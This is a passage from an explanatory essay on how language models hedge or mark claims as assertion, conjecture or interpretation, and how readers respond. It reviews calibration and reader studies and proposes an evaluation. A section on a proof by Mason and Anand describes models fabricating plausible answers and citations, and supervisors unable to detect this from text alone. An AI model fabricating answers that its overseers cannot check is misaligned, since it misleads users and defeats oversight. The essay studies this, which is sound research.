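| **Rank correlation between datasets** | 0.21 on average | 0.32 to 0.90, lower for most models without unhedged sentences |

The error figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 study measured calibration error, which compares group averages, and the 2026 study measured the distance of individual sentences. The rank correlations look very different, but with the unhedged sentences removed, several of the newer figures are nearly as poor as the older ones. The 2025 measure suits a user who wants to know how often "probably" turns out to be right, while a trainer trying to make a model express its own confidence needs the 2026 measure. A model that was confident in many false claims could do well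 on the 2026 measure and badly on the 2025 one.

The 2025 study also asked the models for a percentage instead of a phrase. The phrases were more reliable than the percentages within a dataset, but the percentages did better across datasets for six of the seven models. So an evaluator who wants to know how reliable "I suspect" is in answers about company reports has to measure it on company reports.

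In both studies, a marker's value tended to rise and fall with the model's accuracy on the dataset. The model may therefore be hedging because the subject is hard, not because it doubts the particular claim. Yona, Geva and Matias warn about shortcuts of this kind, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. They suggest comparing models as one way to check for them. If model A's hedges predict model B's confidence as well as they predict A's own, A has probably learned which questions are hard for everyone.

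These measures need adapting for "I read this as", since a model can hold an interpretation with any level of confidence. The evaluator can calculate the share of all uses of the phrase that concern a passage with more than one reasonable reading, instead of averaging confidence. She should do this separately for each kind of document. If the share is 90% in letters to shareholders but only 40% in insurance policies, the phrase is a less reliable sign of ambiguity in the policies.

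### Whether the model grasps the rules of an act

In their October 2026 experiment on Moore's paradox, Zheng and colleagues also tried to test whether models follow the rules behind the wording. Most of their twelve models accepted the paradoxical sentence when the speaker was only reading its first half from a worksheet. In a control, the speaker said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which isn't on the worksheet. The classroom setting lowered acceptance of this sentence by only 4 points with reasoning and raised it by only 10 without, so the models weren't simply accepting anything said in class.

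The rest of the experiment tested whether these judgements come from an understanding of what asserting requires. Zheng and colleagues described twelve possible situations for a speaker called Robin. The situations differ in what is true, what her evidence shows, what she believes and whether she is asserting anything. In one, her evidence shows that a claim is true but she believes it is false, like someone who has read the safety report on a glass walkway and still thinks it will break. Each model rated how likely Robin was to say that the claim was true, that it was false, that she didn't know, or that it was true but she didn't believe it. In a separate step, each model was given one of these remarks and rated how likely each situation was.

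The Qwen, Gemma and Claude Haiku models fitted the rule "assert only what you believe" better than the rule "assert only what your evidence supports". They predicted that the woman on the walkway would say it wasn't safe. (The fourth family, K2, fitted both rules equally well when it reasoned.) But the models didn't apply this rule when they interpreted her words. Most of them predicted that she wouldn't say "It's safe, but I don't believe it" in that situation, then treated the same situation as a likely source of the remark.

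Reasoning made these mismatches more common. When a model had ruled out the remark in a situation, it later accepted that situation as a possible source of the remark 2% to 34% of the time with reasoning off, depending on the model family, and 27% to 58% of the time with reasoning on.

In the sales answer, a model that followed a belief rule would state that the price rise caused the drop as soon as it was convinced, even without evidence that settles the matter, which the knowledge norm also requires. But the experiment is weak evidence that models write this way. Zheng and colleagues asked what Robin was *likely* to say, and people often do say what they believe against the evidence, so the models may just have predicted her correctly. The experiment also used templated English sentences and didn't include the larger proprietary models.

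An evaluator could write similar sentences for the other acts. On Simion's account of conjecture, "I suspect the price rise, and the evidence proves it" should sound wrong, as should "I suspect the price rise, though I have no reason to". "I suspect the price rise, but a lost contract could explain it too" is fine. For interpretation, "I read this as a warning, and it couldn't mean anything else" would sound odd. These examples are much less famous than Moore's, so a model would find it harder to pass by remembering the answer. Passing would still show only that the model can judge what other speakers say, so the evaluator has to look at the model's own writing to see whether it follows the rules itself.

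### Whether the model chose the right act

To do this, she needs texts that people have labelled as assertion, conjecture or interpretation, and the datasets described so far don't supply them. Ghafouri and colleagues had 14 people rate how assertive each text sounded on a scale, which doesn't identify the type of act. Shin and colleagues' call-centre annotators chose only between factual and not factual.

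She could start with 200 claims from the model's answers about documents it didn't see in training. Two annotators see each claim with its mark removed, along with the question and the source, and decide whether the source justifies an assertion, a conjecture or an interpretation. The mark is removed because an annotator who reads "I suspect" may be inclined to agree that a conjecture is appropriate. Two other annotators see the sentence as the model wrote it, without the source, and decide which of the three the wording expresses. A sentence such as "The company says that sales fell" can count as an assertion about what the company says. Reports and guesses could have their own categories in a larger sample.

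All the counts in the rest of this example are invented. Suppose the first two annotators agree on 173 of the 200 claims, or 86.5%. Given how often each of them used each label, they would have agreed on about 45% by chance. Cohen's kappa is then

κ = (0.865 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.75

That would be a good result, since Shin and colleagues' annotators agreed less than this on their full set of claims, even with a detailed guideline. A third annotator can settle the other 27 claims. These should stay in the sample because many are likely to be interpretations.

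She then sets the act each claim had earned against the act that the model's wording performed:

| Earned act | Worded as assertion | Worded as conjecture | Worded as interpretation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assertion** | 108 | 9 | 3 | 120 |
| **Conjecture** | 17 | 30 | 3 | 50 |
| **Interpretation** | 14 | 5 | 11 | 30 |

The model worded 149 of the 200 claims correctly (74.5%), a modest improvement on the 60% it would have scored by wording every claim as an assertion. It was correct on 90% of the assertions, 60% of the conjectures and 37% of the interpretations.

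The first column of counts matters most to the user. The model made 139 flat statements, and 31 of them lacked the backing that a flat statement needs. If she assumed that every flat statement had this backing, she would be wrong about more than one in five of them.

These are also the most expensive errors, because she may change her prices or sell her shares on the strength of them. A needless mark costs her only the time it takes to check. If the model confuses the two marks, she may check the claim in the wrong way, but at least she knows to be careful. Suppose an unearned flat statement costs nine times as much as a needless mark, and confusing the two marks costs twice as much:

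| Error | Number | Cost each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture stated flatly | 17 | 9 | 153 |
| Interpretation stated flatly | 14 | 9 | 126 |
| Conjecture and interpretation confused | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Assertion needlessly marked | 12 | 1 | 12 |

Unsupported flat statements make up 61% of the errors by count and 91% after weighting. The people who will use the answers should set the weights.

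The row for interpretations needs more data before anybody relies on it. With 11 correct out of 30, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 55%. Adding more ordinary claims would narrow this range slowly, so the evaluator should pick passages that readers are likely to dispute.

### What the text alone can't show

All of these checks require an evaluator who can resample the model or open the source. For evaluators who have only the finished answer, Mason and Anand (2026) prove in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, no check on the text alone can reliably separate honest answers from plausible fabrications.

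Their example is a question about what a certain researcher's 2021 study concluded. The study exists in one possible world but not in another. They count a model as honest if it answers correctly with probability at least 1 − ε when the study exists, and declines to answer with probability at least 1 − ε when it doesn't. A model that has only the question to go on must behave identically in both worlds. To be honest in both, its probabilities of answering correctly and of declining would have to add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is impossible when ε is below 0.5 because the sum would exceed 1.

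Looking things up avoids that problem because the model then has different documents in the two worlds. The second part of the proof concerns the supervisor who rewards the model, and who sees only the text and can do only a limited amount of checking. If checking a fabricated study would take more work than the supervisor can do, the supervisor sees the same thing in both worlds and gives the same reward, so the rewards can't train the model to answer in one and decline in the other. Adding more judges doesn't help if each one sees only what the previous one passed on.

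The steps follow from the assumptions, but the assumptions leave out a good deal. Mason and Anand's definition of honesty allows only a right answer or a refusal, so "I recall a study like this but can't confirm it" doesn't count, although it would be honest in both worlds. A model might also learn, from cases the supervisor can check, to decline whenever its documents don't support an answer, and then do the same in cases the supervisor can't check. Mason and Anand limit the result to checks on a model in use, since people preparing training data can spend longer on each example. Even with these limits, a reader of a single answer still can't tell from the words "I suspect" whether the model had any evidence.

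Their proposed remedy is to release more than the text, especially the entropy of the model's probabilities for each next word. They tested it on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions with answers and 100 without. Left unchecked, the models handled 75.8% of the questions correctly. The experiment then allowed checks on a fixed share of the answers and replaced any fabrications with a refusal:

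| Answers checked | Chosen by length | Chosen by entropy | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 3.9 |
| 30% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 2.6 |

The gain is real but modest, and the comparison was only with checking the longest answers first. Mason and Anand didn't run the same comparison with resampling, which also needs only text but requires many answers. An honest "I don't know" has low entropy, like a confident correct answer, so entropy will probably become a weaker signal as models get better at admitting ignorance. Many providers of leading models also don't release the probabilities needed to calculate it.

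Yona, Geva and Matias are more hopeful, though their argument isn't a reply to this proof. They point out that a model can express its confidence faithfully without knowing whether a claim is true. It only has to put into words a signal it already contains, which should be possible in principle. The two positions can both be right, because a model might learn to report its confidence accurately even if a reader who sees only one answer couldn't confirm that it had.

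The sales answer is an easier case than the missing study, because the user has the company report. A reference such as "Results table, page 4" lets the user check the 12% figure quickly. The report has no page to cite for the claim that Norton's gained the customers, and the proof's assumptions fit that claim much better. But a page reference helps only if somebody checks it. Mason and Anand found that fabricated citations had lower entropy than real ones, so the evaluator should have a program look up every reference and confirm that the figure is there.

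## How readers take the marks

A correctly placed mark is useful only if it changes what the reader does. In the sales answer, the marks work if the user quotes the 12% fall as fact, looks for other causes before changing her prices, and rereads the chair's letter before selling shares. They fail if she ignores "I suspect", or if it makes her doubt the 12% figure as well.

### How people read each other's hedges

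The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, ties probability words to numerical ranges, as ICD 203 does for intelligence analysts. "Likely" means at least 66% to the IPCC, but 55% to 80% under ICD 203. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked members of the public in 24 countries what probabilities they thought sentences from the panel's reports conveyed. Their estimates tended to be closer to 50% than the panel intended, so "very likely" sounded weaker than its official 90% or more. The estimates matched the official scale better when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the word.

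People also sometimes take a hedge as politeness. In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) asked people to imagine a doctor telling them that they would "possibly" develop a medical condition. When the condition was deafness rather than insomnia, people thought it more probable and were more inclined to think that the doctor was softening bad news. Users could misread a chatbot's marks in the same way. If the user set the July prices herself, she might take "I suspect the price rise caused the drop" as a kind way of telling her that it did. Giving the evidence and mentioning the lost contract as another possible cause should make this less likely, since someone who is only being tactful has no reason to mention a rival explanation.

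In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk offers a theory of what listeners *should* take from a hedge. He argues that hedges exist to warn listeners when a speaker is in a weak position to know. Without them, a speaker with only a hunch would have to keep quiet or pretend to know. He concludes that a listener with no other evidence may adopt a position no stronger than the one the speaker signalled. If a model writes "I believe the price rise caused the drop", the user may believe it too, but if it writes "It's possible that the price rise caused the drop", she may treat it only as a possibility. Other evidence can justify a stronger position, such as knowing that this model hedges even when it has proof.

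A speaker who hedges is still responsible for having the grounds she signalled. Listeners who repeat her claim can therefore refer challenges back to her, but only if they state it no more strongly than she did. Suppose the model said that the price rise *probably* caused the drop, and the user repeats this to her board. She can point to the model's answer when a director objects, but if she left out "probably", she has to defend the claim herself.

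This account has two drawbacks for a trainer. It allows a speaker who knows something to say "I think". Simion would count this as misuse, and van Elswyk admits that it deprives the listener of a belief she could have had. The account also bases the listener's entitlement on social norms, which people follow partly because they have absorbed them and partly because they fear criticism or a bad reputation. Training may give a model similar habits, but the user needs test results to know how far to trust its hedges.

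Van Elswyk also cites experiments by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues in which people found a mistaken speaker more believable if the speaker had sounded hesitant about the claim. If readers treat chatbots the same way, "I suspect" could protect the model's credibility when the price rise turns out not to be the cause.

### What readers make of a model's phrases

Small differences in wording can have large effects on readers. *Relying on the Unreliable* measured how often people relied on an AI's answer when it began with various phrases. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". "Pretty sure" and "fairly sure" mean almost the same thing, and the figures move in steps of 4 points, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so some of that 16-point gap is probably noise.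 "It's most likely" scored 84%, the same as "I am sure", so some hedges may hardly register with readers.

Even one reader may not attach a single probability to a phrase. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, recruited ten native speakers of each of seven languages. Each person read AI-written answers with different degrees of hedging and gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to attach to each answer. The average range was 22 percentage points wide in Italian, 23 in English and 29 in Hindi. Some people's ranges for the same phrase didn't overlap. The true variation is probably larger, because the team excluded anyone who rated a very confident phrase below 40% or a very doubtful one above 60%. This removed careless participants, but also anyone who honestly reads these phrases in an unusual way.

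Japanese speakers gave the most confident phrases lower ratings than speakers of the other languages did. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the most doubtful phrases higher ratings than the others did. The phrases themselves may account for some of these differences, since a language model wrote them separately in each language and the Japanese ones may have been weaker.

In an earlier study, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou measured whether readers relied on an AI's answers, not how sure the AI sounded to them. Participants were more likely to rely on an answer despite its hedge in Japanese than in English. This is compatible with the ratings that Terranova and colleagues collected, because a reader can notice that a model sounds unsure and still rely on its answer. A trainer therefore can't assume that a translation of "I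 suspect" will have the same effect on people's decisions just because it sounds suitably doubtful.

### Relying less and sorting better

Suppose readers accept 80% of a model's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If a hedge lowers both figures to 50%, it has made readers more cautious, but they still can't tell which answers are wrong. If it lowers only the second figure, to 40%, it has helped them sort right answers from wrong. Studies that report only a fall in trust or agreement can't distinguish these two results.

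An early large experiment on chatbot hedges offers some evidence that they help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of them wrong. One of these groups saw answers without hedges. For the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). Compared with those who saw unhedged answers, people who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the AI, agreed with it less and gave more correct answers. The impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

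Because accuracy rose, people's agreement with the AI must have fallen more on its wrong answers than on its right ones. Half the AI's answers were wrong and only two responses were possible, so if people had just become more cautious and agreed less with both equally, they would have lost a correct answer for each error they avoided, leaving accuracy unchanged. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues supports this. The team assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was right. Readers must have told right answers from wrong ones themselves, perhaps by checking other sources. The result also gives trainers some reason to prefer "I suspect" to "the data suggest".

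Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared models' internal confidence with the confidence of people who read their answers. When the answers came with the models' usual explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right. People's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence. But longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The marked version of the sales answer is longer than the unmarked one, and the extra length could cancel some of the doubt the marks are meant to convey.

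The clearest evidence on sorting comes from a puzzle. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used recordings in which a person who could see the finished pattern told an AI which pieces to place. An instruction such as "the pink piece" might fit several of the 24 pieces, so the AI had to interpret it. The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people in Britain, about 42 in each of five groups, and asked whether they would accept each move or step in. The groups saw the same moves with different information:

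| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| The message, the description and hedges placed by the researchers | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| The message, the description and hedges placed using the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
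| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

Describing the chosen piece reduced people's acceptance of wrong moves about as much as adding the researchers' hedges to that description did. The description showed people how the AI had interpreted the instruction, even though the AI sounded just as sure as before. This suggests that when a model marks an interpretation, stating the interpretation matters as much as admitting doubt about it.

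No real model could place hedges as well as the researchers did, because they knew which moves were wrong and hedged about half of those and none of the right ones. When they placed hedges by the model's own uncertainty instead, 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so the hedges were little better than random. Acceptance of the right moves that were hedged fell from 87% to 49%. The overall differences between the group that saw these hedges and the one that saw only descriptions were not statistically significant, but nothing suggests that the hedges helped.

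The model's uncertainty was least useful when several pieces looked alike. Poelitz and colleagues found that adding similar pieces reduced the accuracy of three models by 12 to 25 points at each step, while their measured uncertainty barely rose. A model would often switch to one wrong piece and be almost as sure of it, rather than spread its confidence across the similar pieces. A model could settle on one reading of the chair's letter in the same way.

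(Poelitz and colleagues describe the 2024 medical experiment as showing no gain in accuracy. Kim and colleagues did report one, for first-person hedges.)

### Whether readers check

A conjecture mark should make readers look for more evidence, at least when a mistake would be serious. Some ways of showing uncertainty seem to make them look for less. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 American graduates with no medical job eight medical questions and AI answers, half of which were wrong. Everyone read the same answers and could open links or search the web. One group got no information about uncertainty. Another saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram of the argument with a score for each step, and a fourth saw the answer with its less certain words shaded in red.

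People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who got no uncertainty information. The argument diagram didn't change agreement, but people who saw it checked less. They opened links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Neither display improved sorting. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

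Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have explained the uncertainty so clearly that people felt less need to look elsewhere. That is a problem when the scores are unreliable, and here the AI was often confident when it was wrong. The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these effects, because the displays also differed in layout and in how the scores were calculated.

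Of the three displays, the diagram is most like the draft rule's marks, which attach to individual claims and come with reasons. A user who reads "I suspect the July price rise, because the drop came soon after it" may feel that she has seen the evidence and needn't look further. The suggestion to check which products lost sales could counteract this, but this would need to be tested in an experiment.

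Outside the laboratory, users check hedged answers only slightly more than others. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. In the three-quarters where the user engaged with a checkable claim, they classified the user's next message as accepting the claim, asking for support or challenging it. The ratio of requests for support to acceptances was about 10% higher after answers with uncertain language than after other answers, and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was about 4% higher. These associations don't show that hedging causes checking, because models probably hedge more on questions where people would query the answer anyway. The transcripts also don't show whether users checked claims outside the chat.

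The same records show why a report needs a real reference. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Biswas and Lin estimate that about a third of the appeals their detector flagged were false alarms, which still leaves a large gap. A reader can't check a claim marked "according to the company's results" without being able to find those results.

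Readers also disagree about what a confidence score measures. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had double-checked the answer, so she didn't need to check it herself. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

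The team then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, physics or medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and could come with sources or with a label, percentage or sentence expressing high or low confidence. On a five-point accuracy scale, people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers 3.62. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. Expressed confidence therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and both effects were small. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator they had seen no longer mattered.

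Some of the materials were odd, such as the low-confidence version of the physics answer, which warned that there "may be disagreement in the math world" about how to find acceleration from force and mass. No such disagreement exists, and a model should never invent a rival view when it marks a claim as an interpretation.

Together, the IPCC results and the interviews by Warren and colleagues suggest changing the draft rule, which allows percentages only on request. A number may help when the wording ties it to a particular claim, as in "I suspect, at about 70%, that the price rise was the main cause". When an answer ends with "Confidence: 70%", readers have to guess what the figure refers to.

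Giving readers something that exposes the error can also help them check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model's explanation helps people judge its answer. It divides answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly without the explanation. The score is the raters' accuracy with the explanation, averaged across the four groups so that easy cases and right answers don't dominate. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time, but scores only 0.5.

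In a small trial, 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. The trial was too small for that drop to mean much, but the explanations clearly didn't help much. For their larger tests, Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters, which agreed moderately well with the students. Neither rewording the explanations to match the model's confidence nor changing their style helped these raters, but adding new information did. In mathematics, that information came from comparing several of the model's solutions and pointing out where they conflicted, and for factual questions it came from an outside fact-check.

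Steyvers and colleagues found that rewording helped. Their result should be given more weight here because their readers were people, who may respond to hedges that a language model ignores. But both the mathematics tests and the puzzle suggest that a trainer should put at least as much effort into the reasons after a mark as into the mark itself.

### Labelling something as opinion or interpretation

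Readers in these experiments never saw the words "this is a conjecture" or "this is my interpretation". The puzzle comes closest, because the AI was interpreting an ambiguous instruction. But the person giving the instruction knew which piece she meant, so she could spot a mistake from a description. A user who asks a chatbot about "colleges in Rochester" also knows which Rochester she means. The user with the company report, however, doesn't know what the chair meant, so a clear statement of the model's reading won't by itself show her if it is wrong.

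Newspapers have a related problem with opinion pieces, because many readers seem to need help telling fact from opinion. The Pew Research Center's 2018 survey, *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*, gave 5,035 American adults five factual statements, meaning ones that evidence could prove or disprove, and five opinions. Only 26% recognised all five factual statements, and 35% recognised all five opinions.

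Readers may overlook labels. In *Story Labels Alone Don't Increase Trust*, the Center for Media Engagement at the University of Texas reported that many people failed to notice whether a news story had a label such as "analysis" or "opinion". A phrase like "I read this as" is harder to miss because it is part of the sentence. Little else from this research can be confidently applied to language models, because an opinion column usually gives the writer's values rather than a reading of a text, the label covers a whole article, and trusting a story differs from knowing which of its claims to check.

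### A reader test for the three marks

A test of the marks has to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the reasons that come with them. It could use five groups, shown here with the price-rise claim:

| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| **Flat** | The July price rise caused the drop. |
| **Reasons only** | The July price rise caused the drop. The drop came soon after it, though a lost contract could also explain it. |
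| **One hedge** | I'm not sure, but the July price rise caused the drop. The drop came soon after it, though a lost contract could also explain it. |
| **Three marks** | I suspect the July price rise caused the drop. The drop came soon after it, though a lost contract could also explain it. |
| **Misplaced marks** | The same as "reasons only", with "I suspect" moved to the 12% figure |

Each person would read eight answers about short documents, such as company reports and insurance policies. Every answer would contain one claim that should be stated flatly, one conjecture and one interpretation. In the "three marks" group, the assertion would have only its page reference, because a bare declarative is itself the mark of assertion, and "I read this as" would introduce the interpretation. In the "one hedge" group, "I'm not sure, but" would introduce both the conjecture and the interpretation.

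For each claim, participants would choose whether to use it now, look for more data or go back to the document. Annotators who have read the documents would decide in advance which step fits each claim. Participants would earn a bonus for choosing that step and lose a little money for each needless check, so that they have a reason not to check everything. They should be able to open the document and some further data, because what people say they would check may differ from what they check.

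The main outcome is a sorting score for each person:

sorting = share of assertions used at once − share of conjectures and interpretations used at once

A reader who uses 80% of the assertions right away but only 40% of the other claims scores 40 points, the difference between the two rates. A reader who has become suspicious of everything might use 45% of the assertions and 40% of the other claims, and would score only 5. The second outcome is whether readers check claims in the right way, by looking for data when a claim is a conjecture and rereading the text when it is an interpretation.

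The test needs more people than the puzzle study had. Suppose scores within a group have a standard deviation of 30 points. Detecting a 10-point difference between two groups with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 140 people per group, or 700 in all. With 42 per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points. The researchers should run the experiment separately in each language the model will use, and retest some people after they have used the marked answers for a few weeks, in case they learn to skip the phrases.

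They should also decide beforehand what would count as failure. The marks fail if the "three marks" group doesn't score at least 10 points higher than "reasons only", because the trainer could then drop the phrases and keep the reasons. They also fail if people in the "three marks" group use noticeably fewer of the assertions, say by more than 5 points, because the marks would then be making people doubt claims they have no reason to doubt. If "misplaced marks" scores as well as "three marks", readers are ignoring where the phrases appear. And if people in the "one hedge" group choose the right kind of check just as often, readers are treating "I suspect" and "I read this as" as the same hedge, and the trainer has no reason to teach the model both.
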